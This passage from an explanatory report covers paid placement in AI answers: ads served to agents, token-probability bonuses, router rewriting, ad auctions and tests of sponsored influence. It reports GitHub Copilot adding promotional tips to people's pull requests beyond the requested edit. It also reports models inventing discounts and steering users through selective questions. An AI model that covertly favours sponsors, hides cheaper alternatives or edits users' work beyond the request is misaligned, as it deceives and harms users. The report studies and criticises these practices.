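Sponsored documents can also reach a model from an ordinary website, without a router. On July 28, 2026, TIME began placing advertisements in the machine-readable versions of its pages, which it serves to about 70 AI agents. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) names Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute as the first buyers. Ally's advertisement gives the model material to answer from, with little to catch a person's eye. API Evangelist (2026) found that it contains a sponsorship notice followed by tables of facts about the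 bank, seven questions with answers, a version of the questions formatted for software, and legal disclaimers.

Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses TIME's articles, called the advertisements deceptive and stopped them from influencing its search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, replied that a labelled page is the most transparent way to give an agent this information. The label does make the page transparent, but the person who reads the agent's answer never sees that page. The label is lost once an agent takes in the text, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity blocks the ads Time hides in its markdown pages* (2026).

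TIME can't guarantee its advertisers that any answer will use their facts. A router could at least guarantee that the model receives them, which might make its placements easier to sell.

Sponsored material may also affect responses to later requests. Some TIME articles get more visits from AI services than TIME can find citations for, which leads Howard to believe that AI companies store what their agents collect. This is weak evidence, since TIME may be missing some citations. Wu and Bao describe a more plausible route. Companies train models on people's reactions to the models' answers, and if some of those answers contain sponsored material, the model may keep favouring the sponsor after the advertising has stopped.

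### Changing the probabilities of the next token

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. Whoever runs the model can add a bonus, b, to the score of a sponsor's name just before the draw. The effect is

new odds = old odds × e^b

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that after the words "I would use," the model gives Acmebase a 1% chance, and treat the name as a single token for simplicity. A bonus of 3 raises the chance to about 17%, and a bonus of 5 raises it to about 60%.

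This takes almost no time, adds nothing to the prompt and leaves the cache intact. The programmer sees an ordinary sentence. Because a model continues from the words already there, it will probably go on to give reasons for using Acmebase, although none of those reasons led to the choice.

A constant bonus makes Acmebase's name more likely everywhere, including in a warning against Acmebase. In code, it could put Acmebase's name on a line where only PostgreSQL's works, and the program would fail. To avoid these problems, the operator would have to apply the bonus only where the assistant was about to recommend something.

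That kind of control requires access to the model while it is running. Some model makers have let customers' requests specify a fixed bonus for chosen tokens. A router could use that option where it exists, but it couldn't adjust the bonus as the answer developed. A router that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could adjust the bonus at every token, which a token-by-token auction for influence would require. It could also retrain the model to favor Acmebase, which would make these adjustments unnecessary.

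### Rewriting the finished answer

OpenRouter already offers to edit finished answers for a harmless purpose. OpenRouter's *Response Healing* describes a feature that repairs data records when, for example, the model has left out a bracket or quotation mark. OpenRouter says a typical repair takes less than a millisecond. The feature works only when the application requests the whole answer at once rather than as a token stream.

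Rewriting an answer for a sponsor is more complicated than replacing a bracket. If the router only changed "PostgreSQL" to "Acmebase," the answer would praise Acmebase for being free, and its sample code might still connect to PostgreSQL. The router would need a second model to rewrite the whole answer consistently. Using Haiku 5.5 to read 700 tokens and write 550 costs about 0.035 cents, only 4% of the price of the original Argon request.

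The delay is a bigger problem. At 100 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes five seconds to write. If the router waits for the full answer before rewriting it, the programmer looks at an empty screen for those five seconds. The router could rewrite one paragraph at a time, but it might already have sent the recommendation by the time it reached a reason that applies only to PostgreSQL.

The programmer's next question can expose the change, because the application sends the altered answer back as part of the conversation. The model then treats the recommendation of Acmebase as its own earlier advice. It may accept that advice, or it may point out that PostgreSQL would be cheaper, in which case the programmer sees the assistant reverse its recommendation for no apparent reason.

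Rewriting is even riskier when a coding agent acts on the answer. If the router changes a command that installs a library, the agent can install software on the programmer's computer that wasn't in the model's original answer. A malicious router could attack the computer in the same way.

### Adding a separate block

Sponsored content can appear in a block separate from the model's text. In a demonstration on ZeroClick's home page, a programmer asks a code editor how to make an app faster, and a card for the database company Redis appears with the label "Sponsored" and a button to add Redis to the project. ZeroClick's *Which platforms let an AI developer earn money from free users* says that developers can show standalone ads like this without altering the model's output.

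The block uses no model tokens. It needn't delay the response either, because the ad server can choose the advertisement while the model is writing. Cached prompts stay intact as long as the application doesn't send the block back as part of the conversation. However, the router depends on the developer to display the block.

A router could insert an advertisement without the developer's cooperation by adding it to the token stream as ordinary text. Most applications would display it, but it would also go wherever else the answer went. If a program expects a record such as {"database": "PostgreSQL"}, a sentence about Acmebase after the record may cause the program to reject the whole answer. A sentence at the end of a code file would usually stop the code from running unless the router formatted it as a comment.

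Even additions that the technical standard allows can cause failures. OpenRouter warns developers that the comments it sends to keep connections open can crash an application that tries to read them as data.

### Copilot's tips in pull requests

In the best-documented case of an AI product adding promotional text to people's work, GitHub's assistant Copilot put the text into pull requests. GitHub is a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a description for the colleagues who will review it.

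On March 30, 2026, Zach Manson, a software developer in Melbourne, reported that a colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and added a line to the description suggesting that readers "quickly spin up Copilot coding agent tasks" from a Mac or Windows computer with Raycast, another company's program for launching applications and searching files. A search found the line in more than 11,000 pull requests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026).

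Other Copilot tips promoted its connections to Slack, Microsoft Teams and several code editors. heise's *Advertisement or tip?* cites a count by the technology site Neowin of 1.5 million pull requests containing a tip. That figure covers more than the behavior Manson complained about. In pavo-etc's Hacker News discussion *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, one commenter traced the tips back to May 2025. Another objected that Copilot itself had created the 1.5 million pull requests, whereas Manson had complained about it editing one written by a person.

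Two GitHub employees explained the tips differently. Martin Woodward, its vice president of developer relations, said in a statement that GitHub "does not and does not plan to include advertisements," and blamed a "programming logic issue" for showing a tip in the wrong place. Tim Rogers, who worked on the Copilot agent, wrote that his team had been including tips to help developers learn new ways to use the agent, and that this was "the wrong judgement call."

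Both explanations can be true if GitHub meant to include the tips but not to put them in pull requests written by people. Windows Latest points to March 24 release notes that support this reading. Previously, when someone mentioned Copilot in a pull request, it opened a separate pull request. After the change, it could work directly on the original pull request, and its tips apparently began appearing there too. Woodward wrote on X that the behavior "became icky" at that point.

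There is no evidence that anyone paid for the tips. Notebookcheck's *More than 11,000 GitHub projects affected* reports that Raycast denied any co-marketing partnership with Microsoft, and a Raycast employee wrote on Hacker News that the company hadn't known about the tips. Another commenter found that the link led to GitHub's own instructions for using Copilot with Raycast. GitHub also had its own product to promote. Ten days before Manson's post, GitHub's *Monitor Copilot coding agent logs live in Raycast* (2026) announced that paying subscribers could follow Copilot's work from inside Raycast. The tips look like GitHub's promotion of Copilot, and many developers reasonably called them advertising even if nobody paid for them.

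GitHub began withdrawing the tips within hours of the story spreading. According to TechSpot (2026), it disabled them in pull requests that Copilot had created and in those Copilot had only edited.

Manson told The Register he had at first suspected that the line came from corrupted training data, an experiment with hidden instructions to the model, or a publicity stunt by Raycast, and he hadn't known that Copilot could edit other people's descriptions. Others could trace the tips to Copilot and count them because the wording was fixed and each tip came with the same hidden marker, "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS." If a model had worded the promotion differently in each description, they would have had no common phrase to search for.

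## How an exchange would auction a place in an answer

A router that sells placements has to choose a sponsor and set a price for each request within moments. Websites already do this through ad exchanges, marketplaces that auction each chance to show an advertisement as it arises. Researchers have also designed auctions for text that a model is writing, and these differ in how much of the answer an advertiser can buy.

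### The auction behind a web page

When someone opens a page with advertising space, the site's software notifies the exchange. The exchange sends a request for bids to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The request usually includes the page's address, the size of the space, the type of device and the visitor's rough location, and often an identifier that links the visitor to earlier browsing. Bidders typically have about a tenth of a second to reply with a price and an advertisement. The exchange picks a winner, the site displays the advertisement, and the exchange bills the advertiser.

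In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the smallest bid that would still have won. Suppose a showing is worth 5 cents to Acmebase, the fictional database company, and its fictional rival Betabase bids 3 cents. Acmebase pays 3 cents whether it bids 4, 5 or 50. If it bids 2, it loses the auction and misses a profit of 2 cents. If Betabase bids 6, Acmebase can win only by paying more than the showing is worth. Acmebase therefore does best by bidding 5 cents, whatever Betabase does.

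Many web exchanges now charge winners their full bid, which gives advertisers a reason to bid less than a showing is worth to them. Advertisers keep adjusting their bids to find the lowest price that wins. Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024) set out to avoid this instability in *Sponsored Question Answering*. Like most researchers who design auctions for AI answers, they build on the second-price idea.

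The exchange can compare a bid per click with a bid per showing by multiplying the click bid by the predicted chance of a click. If Acmebase bids 60 cents per click and the predicted chance of a click is 5%, its bid is worth 3 cents per showing and beats Betabase's bid of 2 cents. Under the second-price rule, Acmebase would owe 40 cents for each click.

### What changes with a prompt

For a routed request, the router takes the website's place. When the programmer asks which database to use for chat history, the router describes the question to an exchange, collects the bids, and adds the winning bidder's material to the prompt, the answer, or a box below the answer.

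An auction that takes a tenth of a second adds little to the seconds a model spends writing an answer, even when the router has to wait for the winner's material before it calls the model. An auction for a box below the answer could run for about five seconds, the time a model takes to write a 500-token answer.

Privacy is harder to preserve. On the web, every company that the exchange invites to bid sees the description, even if it loses. A page's address might reveal that a visitor is reading about databases, but a prompt might contain a company's source code, a customer's name or the details of a lawsuit. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that auctions for each query or token typically expose prompts to the advertisers bidding.

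A router can send bidders a few keywords instead, as applications that use ZeroClick do, or only a category such as "databases." Bidders then know less about what they are buying, because the category is the same for a student's weekend project and a bank's new system. Even then, if the programmer clicks, Acmebase learns that this visitor was asking an AI about databases.

### Selling a sentence at a time

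Choosing the sponsor before the model starts writing costs the least. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes software that looks up advertisements and adds them to the prompt. The software can hold a "segment auction" for each sentence, each paragraph or the whole answer, and the model works the winning advertisement into that segment.

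Each advertiser i bids an amount b for a click, and the software gives its advertisement a relevance score q, which should be proportional to the chance of a click. The advertiser's chance of winning is

b_i × q_i ÷ (the sum of b × q over all advertisers)

In one test, a user asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird* and four invented companies competed for a mention:

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Chance of winning |
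|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 54% |
| Velora | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 22% |
| MassMart | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 13% |
| EspressoEdge | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 11% |

To pick a winner, the software multiplies each number in the fourth column by a random factor, drawn so that each bidder has the chance of winning shown. The largest result wins. For each click, the winner pays the smallest bid that would have won with the same random factors. Suppose the factor is 2 for Velora and 1 for everyone else. BookHaven's result of 2.61 beats Velora's result of 2.16, so BookHaven pays 2.16 ÷ 0.87, or about 2.48, instead of its bid of 3.

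The random factors give every advertiser some chance of appearing. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that their rule maximises a measure of welfare that falls to zero if any advertiser has no chance. This is fair to advertisers but may not benefit the user. For example, if the auction runs separately for each of three sentences, the coffee seller EspressoEdge has a 29% chance of appearing at least once in an answer about novels.

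The researchers ran each scenario 500 times and compared the sponsored answers with ones the model wrote without ads. A single auction that chose three sponsors for the whole answer earned 36% less than a separate auction for each of three sentences. However, its answers were slightly closer in meaning to the ad-free ones, with a similarity of 0.715 against 0.700 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The difference is clearer in the sample answers. When each sentence had to carry its own sponsor, the model recommended *The Help* for dealing with the kind of social issues that it said users of BrainChips technology tackle every day. When the model could choose where to place three sponsors, it recommended two books in the opening sentence and put the advertising in the rest.

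Similarity may be a poor measure of quality, though. Answers with the advertisements attached at the end scored lowest, at 0.671, but readers can skip those advertisements more easily than ones placed within the answer, such as a mention of a chip company in the middle of a book recommendation.

*LERA* (2026), a later design of the same kind, describes auctions held before generation as efficient because they keep bidding separate from the computationally intensive work of writing the answer. But it criticises existing versions for relying on standard retrieval scores, since a document can match the words of a question without making commercial sense as an advertisement for it. *LERA* therefore starts with a rough search, then uses a language model to estimate which of the advertisements are relevant.

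### Putting the user in the price

Mordo and colleagues at the Technion in Israel let advertisers bid on answers that already exist. The model first writes an organic answer. Software then merges that answer with each candidate advertisement to produce one sponsored version per advertiser, and each advertiser bids to have its version shown.

The platform then adds the bid, b, to a score U for how useful the sponsored answer is to the user, and shows the answer with the highest total. The winner pays

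b₂ + U₂ − U₁

where 1 is the winner and 2 is the runner-up. This is the second-price rule with an adjustment for usefulness.

Suppose Acmebase bids 6 cents for an answer with a usefulness of 1, and Betabase bids 4 cents for an answer with a usefulness of 4. Betabase wins by 8 to 7 even though it bid less, and pays 6 + 1 − 4, or 3 cents. An advertiser whose answer is more helpful gets a discount. (If its answer is much more helpful, the formula gives a price below zero, and a real exchange would presumably charge nothing.)

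But the platform has to show one of the sponsored answers, so usefulness matters only for choosing between sponsors. A router could correct this by entering the organic answer as a candidate with a bid of zero. If the plain recommendation of PostgreSQL has a usefulness of 9, it beats both sponsors and the programmer sees no advertising. The router would earn nothing from that request, so it would have a reason to set the scores to make the organic answer rarely win.

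### The token auction

An auction can also sell influence over every word. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes such an auction for space already set aside for advertising, where several companies might share one text. Each advertiser makes a single bid and supplies a language model that writes its preferred advertisement. For each new token, every advertiser's model assigns a probability to each possible token. The auction combines these probabilities into a single distribution, and software draws the token from it.

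Dütting and colleagues study two ways to blend. The linear rule takes an average of the probabilities, weighted by the bids:

q(t) = [b₁ × p₁(t) + b₂ × p₂(t)] ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

Here p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities that the two advertisers' models give to token t, and q(t) is its probability in the blend. The log-linear rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

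q(t) = p₁(t)^(b₁/B) × p₂(t)^(b₂/B) ÷ Z

where B is the sum of the bids and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With more advertisers, each rule gains a term for each.

Suppose the text so far is "For chat history, use" and the next token can only be "Acmebase" or "Betabase." Acmebase bids 2 and Betabase bids 1.

| | "Acmebase" | "Betabase" |
|---|---|---|
| Acmebase's model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
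| Betabase's model | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Linear blend | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Log-linear blend | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The linear figure for "Acmebase" is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 3, or about 0.63. For the log-linear rule, 0.8^(2/3) × 0.3^(1/3) is about 0.577, and the same calculation for "Betabase" gives about 0.304. Dividing 0.577 by the sum of these two values gives 0.66 for "Acmebase".

The linear blend is what a single model would learn from all the advertisers' example texts if each advertiser's examples were weighted by its bid. The log-linear blend corresponds to training a model on a bid-weighted average of the scores the advertisers would give its writing.

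### What a higher bid should buy

An advertiser who raises its bid should get a blend closer to the one it wants. Dütting and colleagues count a blend as closer only if no token's probability moves further from the advertiser's preferred value or overshoots it. If an advertiser wants (0.6, 0.4), then (0.7, 0.3) is better than (0.8, 0.2). But the definition doesn't rank (0.8, 0.2) against (0.5, 0.5), because they miss in opposite directions and nobody knows which the advertiser would mind more.

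A blending rule is monotone if a higher bid never gives the bidder a worse blend in this sense. The linear rule is always monotone, but the log-linear rule can fail to be when there are three or more tokens. For example, one advertiser might want the probabilities of three tokens to be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) while another wants (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If one of them raises its bid from zero to match the other's, the log-linear rule moves the first token's probability from 0.5, which both want, to 0.56.

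Monotonicity makes a second-price payment possible. If the random number that will select the next token is held fixed, a monotone rule has at most one bid at which the result switches from a token the advertiser wants less of to one it wants more of. The advertiser pays that threshold if its bid caused the switch, and otherwise pays nothing.

In the example, suppose the random number is 0.5 and the software picks "Betabase" whenever that name's probability is above 0.5. With a bid of zero from Acmebase, "Betabase" has a probability of 0.7 and appears. The probability falls to 0.5 when Acmebase bids two-thirds, so Acmebase, which bid 2, gets its name into the text and pays 0.67. If the random number is 0.9, "Acmebase" appears even with a bid of zero, and the company pays nothing. Averaged over all random numbers, the payment is

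∫₀ᵇ [Q(b) − Q(x)] dx

where b is the bid and Q(x) is the total probability, at a bid of x, of the tokens the advertiser wants more of. For Acmebase this comes to about 0.22 for the token.

The payment doesn't stop an advertiser from lying about what it wants. Acmebase could submit a model that gives its name a probability of 1 instead of 0.8. The linear blend would then give the name a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.63, which is closer to the 0.8 Acmebase actually wants. Dütting and colleagues assume that advertisers can't usefully manipulate their models, but in a case this simple they clearly can.

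Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, raise the same objection and add that an advertiser might pay for every token of a sentence praising cheap flights to Hawaii, then lose the auction for the next token, which names the airline. A later "not" could also reverse the meaning of words the advertiser had already bought.

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a customised version of Google's Bard model, with advertisements for an invented airline and an invented resort in Hawaii. As the resort's share of the bids grew, the text first advertised only the airline, then both companies, then only the resort. With two competing hotels, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, the text produced under the linear rule sometimes mixed up the names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" or a "Beta Hotel."

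### MOSAIC

Soumalias and colleagues avoid half-bought sentences by auctioning whole replies. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, a model writes a number of candidate replies, each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it, and software draws one reply at random. A candidate's weight in the draw is

(organic probability ÷ generator's probability) × e^(R/τ)

R is the total value advertisers report for the reply. The organic probability is the chance that the model would have written the same reply without a sponsor. The generator is the model that wrote the candidates. Its prompt usually includes a short description of each advertiser, which makes it mention them more often, and dividing by its probability corrects for this. The platform chooses τ, and a higher value gives R less weight.

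Suppose one candidate reply recommends PostgreSQL and the other recommends Acmebase. The PostgreSQL reply has a probability ratio of 1 and no advertiser reports any value for it, so its weight is 1. The Acmebase reply has a ratio of 0.2 and is worth 2 to Acmebase. If τ is 1, its weight is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and it has a 60% chance of appearing. If τ is 2, the chance falls to 35%.

An advertiser's payment depends on what would have happened without it. If Acmebase reported no value, its reply would still have a 17% chance of being chosen. With τ at 1, Acmebase's report raises its expected value to 1.19, and it pays about 0.47. An advertiser that values none of the candidates pays nothing.

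Unlike the token auction, MOSAIC gives advertisers no reason to misreport their preferences, even if the model has written only a few candidate replies. The usual alternative, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, charges each bidder for the losses it causes the others. VCG removes the incentive to misreport only if the platform finds the best possible outcome, and no platform can search every reply a model might write.

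In 1,250 test runs on 50 questions with Meta's small Llama 2 model, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the theoretical best. Without the descriptions in the prompt, writing more candidates didn't help the advertisers, because the model so rarely mentioned them.

### LAMA

In August 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, returned to selling influence token by token, with protections that the original token auction lacked. Their mechanism, the Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction or LAMA, starts from the organic model and tilts it towards each advertiser. Advertiser i's version gives the next token t a probability proportional to

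organic probability of t × e^(V_i(t)/β)

V_i(t) is the value advertiser i can expect if the answer continues with t, minus a penalty for departing from the organic model. The platform sets β, which has the same role as τ in MOSAIC.

LAMA also keeps a running estimate of each advertiser's chance of winning. For each token, software picks an advertiser at random according to these chances and draws the token from that advertiser's version of the model. It then raises the chances of advertisers whose versions gave that token a higher probability. Suppose Acmebase's chance is two-thirds, Betabase's is one-third, and their versions give the same probabilities as in the token auction's table. "Acmebase" again has a 63% chance of being the next token. If that token appears, Acmebase's chance of winning rises from 67% to 84%. If "Betabase" appears instead, Acmebase's chance falls to 36%.

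When the answer is complete, the software draws one winner at random, weighted by each bidder's final chance. The winner pays and gets a link in the text. The others pay nothing, so no bidder is charged for only part of a sentence.

Liu and colleagues prove that an advertiser does best by reporting its values honestly at every point in the answer, whatever its rivals do. It can't wait for a favourable phrase and then contradict its earlier reports, because the platform checks each report against the value the advertiser gave one token earlier. They also prove that the winner's value, minus the penalty for departing from the organic model, is on average within β × ln(n) of the best achievable result, where n is the number of advertisers. For three advertisers, the gap is at most 1.1β.

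Advertisers couldn't calculate a value for every possible next token, so the platform trains a model to do it for them. The proofs assume this model is exact, but its average error in the tests was 7.7%. Advertisers would also have to trust the platform, which collects their money, to report their values for them.

The tests used 1,239 search queries about workouts, vacations and cars, with three real brands competing on each topic. Liu and colleagues compared LAMA with MOSAIC and several simpler auctions. In one of the simpler auctions, each advertiser submits the complete reply it wants, and a second-price auction picks the winner.

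| Method | Revenue | Value to the winner | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 66.5 |
| Second-price auction among advertisers' preferred replies | 0.75 | 0.83 | 65.6 |
| MOSAIC | 0.53 | 0.56 | 60.4 |
| Organic reply, with a second-price auction for the placement | 0.29 | 0.36 | 53.9 |

LAMA came first on every measure, but the much simpler auction among complete replies earned 90% as much. These earnings are simulated, since a model predicted what each placement was worth without any real clicks.

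The organic replies received the lowest quality scores, but the score combines relevance and fluency with criteria such as how natural and factual the advertisement is. A reply without an advertisement probably loses points on the advertisement criteria, so the scores don't show that advertising improves answers.

### Honest bids and false answers

In auction theory, an auction is "truthful" if bidders do best by reporting what a placement is worth to them, whether or not the resulting answer is accurate.

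In the researchers' own examples, the generated text included details that were not in the advertisers' material. In the Hawaii demonstration, the blended text offered a week at the resort for $1,000 and 20% off all of the airline's flights, although the instructions mentioned no prices or discounts. In a MOSAIC example about learning music online, the advertiser InstaTune said it sold instruments and learning aids, but the winning reply described it as offering apps, software and games.

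A LAMA example on beach vacations is subtler. Without advertising, the model suggested the Maldives for overwater bungalows, and Bali and the Caribbean for other reasons. The sponsored answer made the same suggestions but presented them as Expedia's. Tripadvisor had won the auction and got the link, while Expedia got its mention for free. A label on the winner's link would therefore not have disclosed all the advertising in the text.

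These guarantees also cover only the bidders, and the exchange could cheat. If Acmebase bids 6 cents and the next bid is 3, a dishonest exchange could report a second bid of 5.9 and keep the difference. Acmebase couldn't detect this from its own bill.

### Cost, access and the value of a mention

A segment auction needs only one written answer, while the Technion design needs an extra one for every candidate advertiser. A small model can merge the advertisements into the answer, though. At 0.035 cents per rewrite on Haiku 5.5, rewrites for ten candidates would cost about a third of a cent, which a 2.5-cent advertisement could cover.

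MOSAIC is more expensive. Soumalias and colleagues estimate that it uses about as much computing as five ordinary queries, and the software can write the candidate answers in parallel to avoid a long delay. But that estimate applies to a company that runs its own model. A router pays by the token, and 20 candidates of 500 tokens each would cost 10 cents on Gemini 4 Argon, four times what one showing earns at a $25 CPM. The same candidates would cost half a cent on Haiku.

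At every token, LAMA has to run the model once for each advertiser and once more for the organic version. With three advertisers, Liu and colleagues' answers took 3.5 to 3.9 times as long, though the researchers call the overhead small. At that rate, a five-second answer would take 18 to 20 seconds.

The token auction and LAMA also need the probability of every possible next token, so a router that forwards requests to a closed model can't use either. Soumalias and colleagues designed MOSAIC to work through a provider's ordinary interface, but it still needs the organic model's probability for each finished reply, which the provider may not supply. If the organic model writes the candidate replies itself, the two probabilities cancel and the router doesn't need them, but then the replies hardly ever mention a sponsor.

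It is also hard for an advertiser to value a mention in a paragraph. A web advertiser can count clicks on the same banner over thousands of showings, but a model may never write the same sentence twice. MOSAIC's tests measured value by how much likelier a reply was under the advertiser's own model than under the organic one. This shows how closely the reply resembles the advertiser's own copy, but a company would still have to work out what that resemblance is worth in money.

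Xu and colleagues address all of these problems by separating the auction from the writing. The model writes an organic answer, and advertisers compete to place finished advertisements in the gaps between its passages. The platform doesn't need token probabilities, and it can screen and label each advertisement in advance. The model can't invent a discount because it doesn't write the advertisement.

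Advertisers bid in advance on broad categories that Xu and colleagues call genres, so they never need to see the prompt. For each gap in the answer, the platform estimates how well each genre fits, multiplies that estimate by the advertiser's bid for the genre, and adds up the results. Suppose an airline bids 10 cents for "airlines" and 2 cents for "hotels." In a travel plan, the gap after the paragraph on transport might have a 70% chance of matching "airlines" and a 20% chance of matching "hotels," which would make it worth 7.4 cents to the airline. The gap after the paragraph on where to stay might have chances of 10% and 80%, which would make it worth 2.6 cents.

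A VCG auction then assigns the gaps to advertisers. With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 gaps, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop, and a typical answer has far fewer gaps. The platform also needs time to judge the genres. Xu and colleagues tested language models as judges, and the best models' ratings correlated at about 0.66 with the average ratings of 36 people.

Broad genres make the bids less accurate. A budget airline would pay more to reach a family looking for cheap seats than an executive looking for business class, but it can submit only one bid for "airlines." Honest bidding is therefore only approximately the best strategy, though it gets closer to the best as the genres become narrower.

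### Where the user's interest enters

| Auction | What the rule favours | Where the user's interest enters |
|---|---|---|
| Segment auction | Bid × relevance | Only through relevance, a stand-in for clicks |
| Technion design | Bid + usefulness | As a score that the platform adds to the bid |
| Token auction | Closeness to the advertisers' models, weighted by bids | Nowhere |
| MOSAIC | Advertisers' total value − τ × distance from the organic model | Through the distance |
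| LAMA | Winner's value − β × distance from the organic model | Through the distance |
| Genre auction | Advertisers' value for each gap | Outside the formula, because the organic sentences stay as they are |

The token auction could easily represent the user's interests. In the database example, neither advertiser's model outputs PostgreSQL, so the blend never contains it. If the platform entered the organic model as a third participant with a weight of 3, and that model always output PostgreSQL, the linear rule would give PostgreSQL a probability of one half. Mordo and colleagues discuss a similar blend of an organic model with an advertiser's model. Somebody would still have to choose the organic model's weight, and the user doesn't take part in the auction.

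Distance from the organic model is a poor measure of harm to the user. In MOSAIC and LAMA, that distance depends on how unlikely the organic model was to write the same words. Suppose the organic model recommends Acmebase 1% of the time and Betabase 20% of the time. The penalty for always recommending Acmebase is ln(100), or about 4.6, multiplied by τ or β. For Betabase, it is ln(5), or about 1.6, multiplied by the same factor. Betabase gets the smaller penalty even if it costs $500 a month and Acmebase costs $25. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't fully reflect the user's experience, which is why they measured quality separately.

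The genre auction protects the organic answer without measuring its usefulness, but it can sell only the space between paragraphs. Acmebase could buy a place after the paragraph that recommends PostgreSQL, but not the recommendation itself.

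## What sponsorship does to the answer

A tester can find out what a sponsor has changed by asking a model the same question with and without the sponsorship and comparing the answers. The tester should check whether the facts are still true, whether the recommendation is the same, whether the sponsored answer leaves out rivals or prices, and whether it discloses the sponsorship.

One pair of answers isn't enough, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a tester asks which database to use for chat history 100 times, and the model recommends the fictional Acmebase twice. With an instruction to favour Acmebase in the prompt, it does so 60 times. The sponsorship has raised the chance of that recommendation by 58 percentage points. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence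 in this way:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

P is the probability that product x is the one recommended or chosen, for a user with preferences u in context c. The term do(π) means somebody has intervened in the system, for example by adding the instruction, and do(∅) means nobody has.

This number, like the distance from the organic model in MOSAIC and LAMA, measures how much the answer changed. It doesn't measure how much the change hurt the user, so some experiments also compare the answer with the option that best meets the user's needs.

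### An accurate answer that fails the user

Suppose the sponsored answer reads: "Acmebase works well for chat history. It backs up your data every night, and you can set it up in a few minutes. The plan costs $25 a month."

The programmer doesn't learn that PostgreSQL would do the job for free, or that Acmebase paid for the recommendation. A fact-checker could miss both omissions because every sentence in the answer may be true. A "Sponsored" label would reveal the payment but not the free alternative.

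Omissions are harder to measure than errors because the tester has to know what the answer should have included. Qiu and Mei point out that most existing quality measures detect distorted facts but not missing alternatives. Comparing sponsored answers with organic ones can help. If PostgreSQL appears in 95 of 100 organic answers but 10 of 100 sponsored ones, the sponsorship has displaced it.

An assistant can also mislead a user by its choice of question. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones, scored out of 10:

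| | Price | Feature the assistant doesn't ask about | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | $103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B (sponsored) | $114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about the third feature, which the question leaves out, truthfully answers "comfort." A separate program, which isn't given the sponsor's identity, then recommends B. On Li's usefulness scale, B scores 0.525 for this user, compared with 0.760 for A.

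Li tested 40 simulated cases. When a model was told to ask about the sponsor's strength but not its rival's, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. Twelve simulated users ended up worse off and none better off. A second model judged 20 of the recommendations and found all of them consistent with what the user had said, although five were clearly worse for the user than the alternative. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's financial interest but told the model to remain helpful, changed no recommendations. All the cases used one simple template, so they show that this kind of steering is possible but not how common it is.

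### GEM-Bench

*GEM-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of writing advertisements into answers. It used 10 general questions, 120 product searches, and 100 questions sampled from 1,701 that people had asked chatbots about travel, recipes and software. The advertisements for the chatbot questions came from a collection of 6,556 products and brands, and those for the searches came from another collection of 2,215 products.

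One method, Ad-Chat, comes from an earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). A model picks a product that suits the conversation, and the software adds it to the system prompt before the model answers. The other methods start with a finished organic answer. Software then looks for the advertisement and the position that disturb the text least, where the disturbance is

sim(before, after) − [sim(before, ad) + sim(ad, after)] ÷ 2

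Here "before" and "after" are the sentences on either side of the gap, and sim measures how close two sentences are in meaning. If those two sentences have a similarity of 0.8, and the advertisement has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to them, the disturbance is 0.25. In some versions, a model then rewrites the answer to make the advertisement read more smoothly.

A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each quality of the results from 0 to 90 by rating two aspects of it as bad, moderate or good. "Clicks" in the table is the judge's estimate of how likely a user is to notice and follow the link.

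| Method | Chatbot: accuracy | Chatbot: trust | Chatbot: clicks | Search: accuracy | Search: trust | Search: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Chat | 62 | 55 | 78 | 43 | 23 | 88 |
| Insertion into a finished answer | 80 | 69 | 75 | 54 | 37 | 85 |
| Insertion, then rewriting | 80 | 70 | 77 | 60 | 37 | 87 |

Ad-Chat did about as well as the other methods for advertisers but much worse for users. The benchmark's overall score partly hides this, because it averages four measures of user satisfaction with two that matter mainly to advertisers. For product searches, Ad-Chat's overall score is 51, but its average on the four user measures is 32.

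One test question was how to get from Zürich's main station to the Sihlcity shopping centre. Ad-Chat mentioned trams and buses in general, then recommended Megabus, a long-distance coach company that doesn't operate in Zürich. The rewriting method gave the tram lines, the stop and the journey time, and added that the Citymapper app shows live departures. Hu and colleagues think Ad-Chat did worse because the model is prompted to promote products, which makes it behave like a salesman.

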